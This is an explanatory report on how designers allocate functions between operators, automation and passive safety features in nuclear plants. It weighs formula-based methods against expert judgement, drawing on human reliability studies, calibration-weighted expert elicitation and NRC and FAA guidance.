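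This argument still has some force, because a test covers only the situations someone thought to include. The foreword to the 1951 report quoted a warning against the exclusive use of a machine model of human behaviour. The word "exclusive" seems right, because a team can use a measured detection rate and also ask operators what they do that the test didn't cover. This gives the decision a better rational basis, but the team is then no longer deciding by formula alone.

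### Functions interact

The simplest formal rule assigns each function separately to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. This can produce very poor allocations when the same people have to perform several functions at once.

After a tube rupture, someone has to identify the damaged generator while someone also prepares to cool the reactor. In this invented example, operators succeed 95 per cent of the time at either job if it is their only one, and software succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Operators who have to do both jobs at once succeed at each only 80 per cent of the time. If success at one job doesn't affect success at the other, the chances are:

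| Identifying the generator | Cooling the reactor | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Operators | 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% |
| Software | Software | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% |
| Operators | Software | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% |
| Software | Operators | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |

Operators are better than software at each of the two jobs taken alone, so the rule assigns both to operators, which is the worst of the four possible allocations.

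The organisation theorists March, Simon and Guetzkow noticed a similar problem in companies. *Coactive Design* (Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) quotes their remark that treating work purely as a matter of assigning tasks makes the problems of coordination disappear. (This is not the Johnson who wrote the NASA report on cockpit automation.) In practice, the people and machines still have to coordinate. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues) adds that automating part of a job also creates new ways in which people and machines depend on each other. In the third row of the table, for example, the software can't choose a safe way to cool the reactor until the operators tell it which generator has ruptured.

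The reply is that a formula can score whole allocations, as the last column of the table does. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* offers metrics for this purpose. But ten functions with three choices for each (people, machines or both) give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible allocations. A program could score them all if its simulated operator were realistic enough, but no team could try more than a handful with real crews, so somebody has to choose which ones to try.

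Experts also have difficulty accounting for how functions interact. The 1983 panel considered functions one at a time too, and relied on a second team to look at the whole job. Interaction is therefore a good reason to reject function-by-function methods of either kind, but it doesn't favour judgement over calculation.

### Automation changes the work

A formula that scores whole allocations still requires estimates of how well people will perform in each one. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) deny that designers can get these estimates by comparing people and machines. (MABA-MABA, from "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list and its successors.) They reject the substitution assumption, which treats human strengths and weaknesses as fixed. They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people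 work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker added in 2005 that using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody anticipated, rather than simply replacing a human weakness.

A formula uses people's performance to choose an allocation, but the allocation then changes their performance. Engineers measure operators on today's plant, who practise manual control every week. Operators of the automated plant won't get that practice, so the measurements may not apply to them.

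Part of this objection concerns measurement, which the team can address by estimating performance under the new arrangement, trying it in a simulator, and measuring again after a year of operation. The team can still measure performance when the change is qualitative. For example, operators who no longer practise are doing a different kind of job, but engineers can count how often those operators isolate the wrong generator.

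The unanticipated changes are more troublesome. No formula would have had a term for the night-shift operators Bainbridge describes, who switched their plant to manual, because no designer expected them to do that. A panel of experts could easily have missed it too, although an experienced operator might have guessed. When nobody can foresee how people will adapt, it is sensible to introduce automation so that the team can reverse it, watch what happens, and revise the allocation. This procedure is rational, but a calculation done once during design can't replace it.

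In the 1997 debate, Woods argued that rational allocation is possible, but by 2002 he and Dekker were recommending that developers stop asking "who does what". The two positions are compatible if he thought that designers can reason about automation in ways other than comparing abilities. Speakers in a staged debate may also argue for a side they don't fully believe in. Dekker and Woods would instead ask how to make people and automation get along together, which is a good question, but Sheridan pointed out in 2004 that nobody had yet worked out what cooperation between people and machines means in useful terms.

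### No list of criteria is complete

According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most allocation methods start by comparing what people and machines can do, then consider secondary factors such as cost, regulations and workers' health and safety. The list of secondary factors can always be extended.

Trifonov and Levit (2026), writing about education in *The generative paradox*, propose developmental function allocation, which counts the skill people retain as one of the results of an allocation. They want designers to consider what people can still understand, challenge, repair and adapt when an AI system changes or is no longer available. In four experiments they cite, with 3,562 participants in total, people produced better work with generative AI, but the improvement didn't consistently last when they next worked alone. In a field experiment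 on mathematics, unrestricted access to AI improved students' results while they had it but made their unaided results worse soon afterwards. A more restricted AI tutor, designed with input from teachers, largely avoided this loss.

The 1951 report already mentioned the loss of skill, and the 2000 design procedure made it a primary criterion. Trifonov and Levit also include the skills of people who are still learning and a profession's ability to train its successors. A plant could pass every test with its current operators and still have nobody able to teach future operators to identify a ruptured generator by hand.

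A supporter of formulas can answer by adding a term. For example, the team could switch off the software in a simulator once a year and require crews to identify the right generator in at least 90 per cent of trials. That rule would be reasonable, but it would capture only part of what Trifonov and Levit mean by retained skill, which they explicitly describe as a profile rather than a single score. The profile covers understanding, justification, noticing errors, recovering from them, and adapting to new cases, and a person may be strong in one and weak in another. They also accept that different researchers may protect different parts of the same task, so two plants could adopt the criterion and write quite different rules.

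Incompleteness is a limited objection to formulas, because an omitted criterion matters only if it would change the choice. If automation leads by 20 points on a scoring sheet, and everyone agrees that retained skill can't be worth more than 5, the team needn't measure skill precisely, but it should if the lead is only 2 points. Experts also forget criteria, and a missing one is easier to spot on a written list than in an expert's unwritten judgement.

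The new criterion is evidence that allocation has a rational basis. Trifonov and Levit give reasons for it, cite experiments, and make predictions that could prove false. A designer could change an allocation because of their argument, although no existing formula had led anyone to look for the criterion.

### People disagree about costs and values

People would weigh the criteria differently even if the list were complete. Pulliam and colleagues gave this as one reason for leaving the decision to experts, but experts have no special authority over how much a plant should pay to reduce a risk.

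In the invented expected-cost example, automation was the better choice only if a missed rupture was more than about 225 times as bad as a needless isolation. Suppose a plant manager puts the figure at 100, an operator at 150 and a neighbour at 1,000. Their mean is about 417, which favours automation, but their median is 150, which favours the operators. The formula doesn't determine how to combine their values, so the team would have to choose a rule, and people who can do the arithmetic will know in advance which rule gives them what they want. *Function allocation in complex systems* recommends involving everyone with an interest in the system, which makes this disagreement harder to avoid.

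The formula at least shows what they disagree about. All three may accept the detection rates and differ only over the relative harm. If the manager raised his figure to 300 and the operator raised hers to 250, all three would favour automation without having to agree on the exact relative harm.

People can also give reasons for their values. If the plant has bought other safety equipment on the assumption that a missed rupture is 500 times as bad as a needless isolation, the manager should explain why he uses 100 here. He may have a good answer, or he may change his figure. Some conflict may still remain, because the manager pays for lost electricity and the neighbour breathes the air. A regulator could legitimately settle it without showing that either was wrong.

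Of the five objections, this one comes closest to showing that allocation has no rational basis, but it applies only to the choice of weights. Once the weights are fixed, some allocations are clearly better than others. A panel faces the same difficulty, because a chair who decides after a short discussion has in effect chosen weights, and nobody else may know what they were.

### Designing for interdependence

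Johnson and colleagues offer coactive design as an alternative to dividing the work first and dealing with coordination afterwards. The designer identifies how people and robots depend on each other and builds the system to support those dependencies. A dependency is hard if the job can't be done without help, and soft if help would make the job quicker or more reliable.

Giving one kind of help can create a need for another. A blind person needs a guide dog to avoid obstacles, and the dog needs the person to tell it where to go. Someone who only allocated "avoiding obstacles" to the dog would miss the second need, which didn't exist until the dog arrived.

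The designer begins by dividing the work into tasks, as in ordinary task analysis, and listing the abilities that each task requires. For each possible performer and helper, the designer then fills in a colour:

| Colour | For the performer | For a possible helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Could make the work more reliable |
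| Orange | Can do only part of it | Has to help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The designer uses the colours to work out what each partner must be able to see of the other (observability) and expect of it (predictability), and how each can influence the other (directability). An earlier robot built by Terrence Fong is a simple example. When it couldn't determine whether it could drive over an obstacle, it sent its operator a picture and asked. The picture made the obstacle observable, the operator could rely on the robot to ask before going ahead, and the answer changed what the robot did. If the operator didn't reply in time, the robot decided for itself.

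Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over rough ground, attach a hose to a tap and drive a car. At first, Johnson's team tried to automate picking up the hose by replaying a recorded series of movements. This often failed, because the robot couldn't detect whether it had gripped the hose and the operator no longer had a chance to check. The team then let the operator step through the movements one at a time, but the operator still had to start again after any mistake. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement.

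In the five hose trials, the robot ran 50 of these recorded sequences, half without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the rest by controlling individual joints. Without the joint commands, the team would have failed three of the five trials. A formula that valued each control by how often people used it would probably have removed the joint controls.

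Johnson's team won with a score of 52, against 39 for the runner-up. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the design method, because the teams also differed in skill and software. Johnson's team, for instance, had put a lot of work into its walking algorithm.

Coactive design still involves allocation. The team assigned walking to the robot because the operator's commands arrived at least half a second late, and assigned recognising the hose to the operator because they thought software would never be as reliable. Both choices rest on comparisons of people and machines much like those Fitts made. Coactive design adds a systematic search for useful help and a willingness to support several allocations of the same task at once. Johnson and colleagues concede that choosing how to provide the help will probably remain "more of an art than a science".

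For the tube rupture, the method might lead a team to let either the operator or the software identify the generator, with each able to see and check the other's evidence. That could avoid a difficult choice between them, but it costs more to build and test. Someone would also need to decide in advance which answer to use if the two still disagreed as the deadline approached.

Researchers are still trying to make this approach practical. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, reviewed 120 articles and produced fourteen rules of thumb, which they revised after trials with two groups of practitioners. One rule is to show data in context, since a marathon runner's slow resting pulse may set off a hospital alarm needlessly. The thirteen practitioners in the second group rated how well designs followed each rule, from 1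 to 5, and explained their ratings. The rules can help a reviewer find a poor display, but the ratings are expert judgements, and a good display doesn't determine who should make the decision.

### Lintern's defence of function allocation

Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, replied to critics who wanted to abandon function allocation. He agreed they had raised real problems but thought their remedies could cripple the discipline. Engineers have to decide what equipment to build, and he thought human factors specialists who refused to discuss what it should do couldn't expect engineers to take them seriously.

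This practical argument is convincing, because someone still has to decide whether a person or the automation closes a valve. Dekker and Woods could fairly respond that asking this too early makes designers overlook how the crew will work with the automation. Designers can avoid that by considering both questions together, roughly as coactive design does.

Lintern also argued that the critics' case seems credible only to people who expect science to be objective in a way it can't be. He considered subjectivity inescapable in any science, and thought that a discipline that analyses and designs people's work should accept it. On this view, the fact that an allocation depends on judgement is no reason to stop allocating functions. His defence gives up the claim that a formula could replace the designer, so it won't help anyone who wants the same inputs always to give the same answer.

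Lintern's defence of subjective judgement also leaves open whether designers' judgements are reliable enough to depend on, and it works only if they are. Judgements can be careless, and two experienced designers may disagree because one of them is wrong.

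## How reliable is the expert judgement that allocation depends on?

Formulas have problems, but expert judgement may be no more reliable. To test it directly, researchers could give several panels the same description of a plant, compare their allocations, and find out which ones worked. Hardly anyone seems to have done this. Comparing the allocations would be fairly cheap, because the panels would need only a paper design. Finding out which ones worked would require building, or at least simulating, several versions of the same control room.

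As its title indicates, *A Critical Assessment of Task Allocation Methods and Their Applicability* (Older, Waterson and Clegg, 1997) assesses the methods, which is different from testing the allocations people reach with them. The people who use such methods may not demand better evidence. Stanton and Young report in *Is utility in the mind of the beholder* that, in a 1995 survey about product evaluation, how often people used a method depended heavily on how easy it was to use.

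The closest evidence to direct observation is a study that recorded what ten system designers said while they allocated mental work in three production-planning scenarios. The designers started with an automation technology they had already chosen and worked out how to apply it, instead of first analysing what users needed. Ten people doing one kind of work is limited evidence, but if designers commonly work this way, two expert panels might agree only because their members know the same technology.

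### Estimating how often operators fail

Many allocations depend on judging how likely operators are to fail at a particular action, and there is better evidence about this judgement. Specialists in human reliability analysis (HRA) estimate these probabilities for nuclear safety studies. They don't decide what to automate, so their record is only indirect evidence about allocation panels. Still, a panel that can't estimate how often operators would fail to isolate a steam generator will struggle to compare operators with software for that task.

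The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a test in which thirteen teams of analysts predicted how fourteen licensed crews would handle emergencies in a full-scope simulator at Halden, Norway. The organisers kept the predictions and the crews' results apart until they had written up both. In *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study*, Boring, Forester and colleagues contrast this with earlier benchmarks, which mainly compared methods with one another.

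One of the emergencies was a steam generator tube rupture. According to the NRC, every crew identified and isolated the damaged generator in the ordinary version. In a harder version, the radiation readings that normally help to identify it had failed, and seven of the fourteen crews didn't succeed. One team of analysts had put the chance of failure at 2 per cent. They had assumed that a crew following the emergency procedures would have nothing left to diagnose.

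For a typical action in the tube rupture, the teams' estimates differed by a factor of about a hundred, even after excluding the highest and lowest. In the other emergency, a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, they differed by a factor of ten or slightly more. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator couldn't correct them with a standard adjustment.

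The simulator is a much better test of estimates for hard actions than for easy ones. If none of fourteen crews fails at an easy action, the true chance of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 13 per cent, so most estimates would be consistent with the result.

Analysts who agreed with each other weren't necessarily right. In the harder version of the water-supply emergency, the crews needed to start a backup method of cooling the core before the steam generators boiled dry. Seven of the ten crews were too late, but all seven started the cooling before the core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had followed the usual practice of assuming that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail at the next step.

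### The same method in different hands

The teams in the Halden study mostly used different methods, so it was hard to tell whether their disagreements came from the methods or the people. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by having at least two of its nine teams use each of four methods. The teams could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers. They disagreed less than the Halden teams, but still significantly, and some that reached similar probabilities had different reasons for them.

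Two teams that used the same method estimated how long crews would take, and the researchers compared these estimates with the times of real crews in the plant's simulator:

| What the crew had to do | One team's estimate | Another team's estimate | Time that crews took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start backup cooling after losing the water supply | 21 minutes | 13 minutes | 10–17 minutes |
| Isolate the damaged generator in an ordinary tube rupture | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | 14–21 minutes |
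| Isolate it when the rupture follows a loss of the water supply | 15 minutes | Over 40 minutes | 34 minutes to over an hour |

Suppose a panel would automate isolation only if crews needed more than thirty minutes to do it. For the case in the last row, the panel would keep isolation manual if it relied on the first team's estimate and automate it if it relied on the second team's. The second team was much closer in that case, but both teams were too optimistic about the ordinary rupture.

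Small differences in estimated time can also greatly change the calculated probability of failure. For another action with a tight deadline, raising the estimate from seven minutes to nine increased that probability from 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

Using a fixed formula didn't remove the disagreement. Two teams used a method that multiplies a basic error rate by a factor for each condition that makes the work harder. Both noticed that a water flow reading would mislead the crew. One team counted this as complexity, for which the largest multiplier is 5, and the other counted it as a display problem, for which the largest is 50. Forester and colleagues thought both choices were reasonable.

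More effort didn't reliably help either. Two teams used another method, and one spent 250 hours on the analysis while the other spent 90. The team that spent longer generally gave probabilities almost ten times lower, and both teams were too optimistic about the two hardest actions. Talking to people at the plant seems to have been more useful. In the group of teams that includes the two in the table, those that interviewed trainers and operators more thoroughly generally came closer to the crews' results.

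*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes the differences partly to unclear guidance, so the depth of an analysis depends largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience. Clearer instructions might therefore make allocation panels more consistent too, though the panels could all end up making the same errors.

Errors as large as these can reverse an allocation. In the invented expected-cost example, software misses 1 per cent of ruptures but raises more false alarms than the operators do. If operators miss 2 per cent, as one team of analysts predicted for the harder rupture, software is the better choice only if a missed rupture is more than about 900 times as bad as a needless isolation. If operators miss half, as the crews did, the threshold is about 18. (Software that relied on the failed radiation readings would do worse too, so a real comparison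 would be less one-sided.)

### Experts compared with fixed rules

Psychologists have long compared expert judgement with fixed rules. Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in 1954 and concluded that they strongly favoured statistical rules. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with making the comparison central to applied psychology.

Grove and Meehl found in a review of 136 studies that rules almost always did at least as well as experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports that rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average in studies of human health and behaviour. Rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in only a few. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) also reports that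 statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than experts in 67 studies of mental health predictions.

An advantage of 10 per cent is modest, but an expert who merely equals a simple rule costs more and takes longer.

These results are hard to apply directly to allocation. Without a good record of how past allocations turned out, designers can't fit a rule to them or show that the rule beats a panel of experts.

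However, some of the advantage of rules probably comes from their consistency, which doesn't require such a record. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that formulas often predict better than experts even when they weight every factor equally. An allocation panel could therefore rate every function on the same few scales, add up the ratings, and reconsider any function whose total conflicts with the panel's conclusion from discussion.

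The U.S. benchmark illustrates why rating and combining are separate skills. One team, which included someone with experience of nuclear operations, described what might go wrong better than the other team using the same method. But its probabilities hardly distinguished the easy actions from the hard ones.

Meehl recognised that an expert may know something that should override the rule. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, in the tube rupture, discovering that the turbine-driven pump is the only source of feedwater is a reason to depart from the usual steps. But a panel that feels free to make exceptions may make too many.

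### When is an expert's intuition worth trusting?

Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors in judgement, and Gary Klein for studying how experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

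An instructor at a nuclear plant meets both conditions fairly well when judging whether a crew can handle an ordinary tube rupture in the present control room. The instructor has watched many crews try and seen the results within an hour or so. Rarer emergencies are harder to judge. In the U.S. study, one team was too optimistic about the hardest action, apparently because of how it interpreted the trainers' comments on timing and complexity.

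Designers of a new plant find it much harder to learn which allocations work. Years may pass before anyone operates the plant, and by then the designers may be working on something else. If an operator makes a mistake, it may be unclear whether the allocation, the display or the training caused it. New automation also changes the cues that designers rely on, so even a designer with thirty years of experience may have learned from control rooms that work differently.

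A person's judgement may be good on one question and poor on another. An engineer who has maintained a type of valve for years has had plenty of feedback about how often it sticks, but nobody on the panel has had feedback about how well operators will identify a ruptured generator after software has done it for them for ten years. Kahneman and Klein warn that experts may not notice when they have moved from questions they have had feedback on to questions they haven't.

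This is a good reason to test doubtful allocations in a simulator early, since that gives designers some of the feedback they would otherwise lack.

### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

When experts disagree about a number, an organiser can test them on questions with known answers, then give more weight to the more accurate ones. Roger Cooke's classical model is a well-known way to do this. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, judging the chance that the true value is below them to be 5, 50 and 95 per cent respectively.

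If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5 per cent of the true values will be below the low figures, 45 per cent between the low and middle figures, 45 per cent between the middle and high figures, and 5 per cent above the high figures. The organiser measures how far the results depart from this pattern with:

D = 2n × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges

Here n is the number of test questions, s is the proportion of true values that fell in a range, and p is the proportion that should have. The calibration score is the probability that an expert who judges uncertainty perfectly would get a D at least this large by chance, approximated using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

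Suppose two experts each answer ten questions about how long crews took over various actions in the simulator:

| | Below the low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges were too narrow. Six of the ten true values fell outside them. Narrow ranges also increase an expert's weight in the model, but much less than good calibration does, so B would get almost no weight. The organiser can also exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

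An allocation panel could use these weights to combine its members' estimates of how long crews would take to isolate a generator using a new display. Before using a language model as an assessor, the panel could test it on the same questions and ask it to allocate the same function a hundred times to see how often its answer changed. No published study seems to have tested language models in this role yet.

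The test questions have to resemble the question the panel needs to answer. An expert who is accurate about today's crews may be no better than anyone else at predicting how crews will use software that doesn't exist yet. The organiser also can't write a test question about how much worse it is to miss a rupture than to lose a day's electricity, because that question has no known answer.

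## Which methods are used in practice, and what do regulators ask for?

Designers of American nuclear plants must explain their function allocations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they don't have to pass a calibration test before making them. NRC staff recently reviewed about forty years of published allocation methods to see whether the agency's guidance needs updating.

### Methods published since 1983

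*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, published on 31 December 2025, covers work that appeared after the NRC's 1983 reports on allocation. The staff tested 67 search terms, dropped three that found nothing relevant, and entered the other 64 separately in three databases. They then narrowed down the results:

| Stage | Sources left |
|---|---|
| After removing duplicates | 8,729 |
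| After reading titles | 2,088 |
| After reading abstracts | 638 |
| After a first look at the full texts | 164 |
| Final set, including additions from reference lists | 123 |

Two people read each abstract independently. They could see each other's decisions on the abstracts, but not on the full texts. The staff also searched the papers' reference lists and found another 102 items, 44 of which met their criteria.

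More than 39 per cent of the final 123 sources (about 48) were clearly qualitative. They describe possible allocations and give criteria for them, but no measurements. Nearly 25 per cent (about 30) were quantitative. These often model or simulate the work and measure how well people perform. Mixed methods came in between, often taking a familiar scale of automation and using measurements to choose a level or check it afterwards.

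The staff expected that quantitative methods might be newer, but found no significant correlation between the type of method and the year of publication (r = 0.04, p = 0.61). If the calculation used all 123 sources, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.22, so there may have been a slight shift towards quantitative methods but not a large one. The staff think these methods seem new because researchers often use them with robots and adaptive automation.

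To keep the work manageable, the staff ignored any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, and they give function allocation and levels of automation as examples of topics that large. The reference lists were meant to fill this gap. They may have supplied as many as 44 of the 123 sources, which suggests that the database search missed a lot.

The staff also left out research on driving because they thought drivers' tasks were too different from running a nuclear plant. This probably affected their finding that 112 of the 123 sources discuss levels of automation, because the main alternative, in which people and machines control something jointly, is most common in research on driving.

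At least one of the review's citations is wrong. Its reference for the assembly job shared by a person and a robot leads to a paper about communication networks linking satellites, aircraft and ground stations. The example still illustrates dynamic allocation, but readers can't treat it as evidence that the method works.

A more basic limitation is that the review counts publications, so its percentages reflect what researchers write about and only indirectly what design teams do. Engineers at a company may use one method for twenty years without publishing anything about it, and the staff acknowledge that technical reports from manufacturers and private companies are often hard to get.

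### What the published methods recommend

Of the 123 sources, 111 discuss how to keep people "in the loop", meaning aware of what the automation is doing and ready to take over. According to the NRC staff, all of these favour dynamic over static allocation. Most recommend letting the operator decide when the allocation changes. The great majority also recommend a moderate level of automation, which the staff equate with levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale.

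This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the qualitative methods descend from the 1978 scale or its 2000 revision, so their similar conclusions aren't independent. Onnasch and her colleagues had also cast doubt on medium levels of automation in their 2014 meta-analysis.

The advice also leaves open the choice between levels 5 and 6, which the tube rupture team had to make. Both count as moderate, but if the operator is distracted, level 5 software waits while level 6 software goes ahead.

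Few of the papers name the Fitts list, but nearly all those on keeping people in the loop say that people should make the decisions and machines should do the routine work. The staff say this is because current machines can't develop or exercise judgement. However, some of these papers are decades old, so part of the agreement is about machines that are now obsolete.

The review gives more practical advice on preserving skills. Operators can take over an automated task from time to time to stay in practice. At US airports, training images are mixed in with real baggage scans, because real weapons are so rare that screeners might otherwise stop looking carefully. Crews in US missile defence train on a copy of their control system, since they may never have to use the real one. Operators at a nuclear plant could similarly practise identifying a ruptured generator without the software's help.

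### What NUREG-0711 asks an applicant to show

The NRC uses NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), to review applications for new plants and for changes to existing ones. The review has twelve elements. Function allocation is the third, after a review of operating experience and before task analysis, and the last is monitoring how people perform once the plant is running.

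Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2022), in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, quote the main criterion for allocation. Applicants should assign functions to a level of automation, anywhere from manual to fully automatic, and identify the technical bases for doing so. NUREG-0711 gives examples of acceptable bases:

- **Operating experience.** If an allocation worked well in earlier plants, the designers may keep it. If it caused problems, they may change it.
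- **Human limits.** Designers may automate work that needs a very fast response, constant repetition or very precise control.
- **Human strengths.** Designers should give people the work that needs their knowledge and judgement, or that keeps them aware of the situation.

For some functions, such as tripping the reactor, these bases all support the same allocation. For isolating a ruptured steam generator, they support different ones, because the slow response at Ginna is a reason to automate and the possibility of conflicting readings is a reason to leave the task to the operator. NUREG-0711 lets an applicant rely on any one of these bases or a combination of them, and its examples don't rank them. Two applicants could therefore submit opposite allocations, both with acceptable reasons.

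In this report's terms, the NRC asks applicants for a documented argument and expects them to reach it by an orderly process. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, describes this process as a structured approach that the team can repeat as the design develops. Neither the argument nor the process has to include a score or a fixed rule.

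A measured result is more likely to come later, when applicants have to evaluate and validate the finished control room. The team could then time crews as they isolate the generator. That would show whether the chosen allocation works, but not whether another would have worked better, because nobody builds a second control room for comparison.

NUREG-0711 is guidance and isn't legally binding. Higgins and colleagues point out that binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders. They also found the guidance adequate for reviewing how operators monitor adaptive automation and detect its failures, but not for reviewing what triggers a change of allocation. A reviewer therefore had little guidance for judging whether the software should take over a task at a given moment.

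The technical basis for NUREG-0711's advice on allocation comes mainly from a literature review done for the NRC in the early 1980s, before NUREG-0711 was published. A replacement is in progress, and *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* appeared online in the proceedings of a human factors conference in September 2025.

### The 2026 rule for advanced reactors

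The NRC has also put function allocation into a regulation, Part 53, which is a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the Commission affirmed Part 53 on 25 March 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that it took effect on 29 April. Companies can still apply under the older rules instead.

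The final text is in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the online version of section 53.730, as it stood in July 2026. Paragraph (d) requires two documents:

1. A functional requirements analysis, which explains how the plant satisfies its safety functions and the criteria for them.
2. A function allocation, which describes how the plant assigns those safety functions to "human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features, and/or inherent safety characteristics".

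Paragraph (d) is even less demanding than NUREG-0711, because the applicant has to describe the assignments but isn't explicitly required to give reasons for them. A related section, eCFR's *Design requirements*, requires the combinations to be "appropriate", which gives a reviewer grounds to ask why the applicant chose them. The section also requires the applicant to evaluate how the design and human actions will together keep the plant safe.

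The same section is much stricter about equipment. Applicants must demonstrate that each required design feature meets its criteria, using analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination. A company has to demonstrate that a relief valve works, but it can support its decision about who opens the valve largely with a written account. That difference is understandable, since engineers can test a valve hundreds of times before the plant opens but can't do the same with a crew's judgement in a rare emergency.

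Other parts of section 53.730 settle some allocations in advance. Licensed operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed, however automatic the plant is. The operators on shift must also have access to someone with engineering expertise for situations that their procedures and training don't cover, so the Commission, like Fitts and his colleagues in 1951, expects people to deal with the unexpected.

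The rule distinguishes plants that need operators to limit the consequences of an accident from "self-reliant" plants, which don't. Applicants for the first kind must support their staffing plans with human factors analysis. Self-reliant plants need fewer human actions, but their operators must still monitor the reactors continually, which is the kind of work the 1951 report warned against giving people. A company that has automated everything else will still have to find a way to keep its operators alert.

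Part 53 may change again because the NRC is carrying out what K&L Gates calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, as a presidential order requires. The NRC has already proposed amending other sections, including the definition of construction.

### When a physical process does the work

Part 53 gives designers more to choose from than people and automation. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* explains the three additions:

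| Type | How it keeps the plant safe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active safety feature | Equipment that needs external power, signals or force | A motor-driven pump |
| Passive safety feature | Equipment that works through gravity, natural circulation or differences in pressure | A cooling loop in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks |
| Inherent safety characteristic | A property of the reactor or its materials that removes a hazard | A nuclear reaction that slows down as the reactor gets hotter |

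The categories are hard to distinguish. The NRC staff list natural circulation under passive features, but in their account of a tube rupture they call it an inherent characteristic. The difference matters because a passive feature includes pipes and valves, which people can install or maintain badly. If an applicant classified natural circulation as inherent, a reviewer might not ask about the valves.

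Suppose, with invented figures, that a passive cooling loop fails once in 10,000 uses when set up correctly, but maintenance workers leave one of its valves in the wrong position once in 1,000. The loop would then fail about eleven times in 10,000 uses, and about ten of those failures would come from human error. An allocation that recorded the cooling only as "passive" would correctly describe who acts during the emergency but omit the maintenance errors that cause most of the risk.

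The usual question of whether a person or a machine would do the work better doesn't fit this case well. The people who matter most are the maintenance crew, who did their part months earlier. Operators can trip the reactor by hand if an automatic trip fails, but they can't replace natural circulation by hand if it stops. They would need a pump or another cooling system, and would have to notice in time that they needed it.

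According to the NRC staff's review, Green and two colleagues suggested in 2025 that reviewers of such designs should assess how well a plant withstands human error. This differs from comparing the abilities of people and machines. A team could assume that the operators do nothing, or do the wrong thing, and calculate whether the reactor stays safe. For a plant that depends little on its operators, that calculation may be more informative than any rating of their skill.

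The staff also point to a 1993 framework by Hilburn and colleagues. It describes an allocation by features such as who has authority, what triggers a change and how often changes happen, so it might apply whether a person, a computer or a physical process does the work. However, a physical process such as gravity can't hold authority or return it to an operator. The staff end their review by asking what framework could manage functions across people, computers and physical processes, which suggests they don't think one exists yet.

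### A stricter test in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, includes a chapter on automation in its human factors design standard. *Automation* states that designers may automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement. It also requires automated systems to keep the user in command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail.

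| Document | What it asks of an allocation | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0711 | A level of automation for each function, with technical bases | A documented argument and an orderly process |
| Part 53, section 53.730(d) | A description of how people, automation and physical features share the safety functions | A documented description |
| FAA design standard | Better performance, with no less human involvement | A result, which designers could measure |

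The FAA's rule comes closest to a measurable criterion, because a team could compare performance with and without the automation. However, the rule can only forbid automation that doesn't improve performance. If software that isolates a steam generator improved on the crew's performance, designers still wouldn't have to use it.

The condition about human involvement is harder to apply. Taken literally, it would rule out most automation, since software that closes the valves leaves the operator less involved in closing them. Designers could instead read it as protecting the operator's part in the overall job, but they would then have to judge how much involvement is enough, and the rule would no longer be fully measurable.

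The NRC more readily accepts that a machine should act alone, because some reactor functions must be carried out faster than people can act. Requiring an operator to approve every automatic trip would keep the operator in command but make the reactor less safe.

### Adding automation to an existing plant

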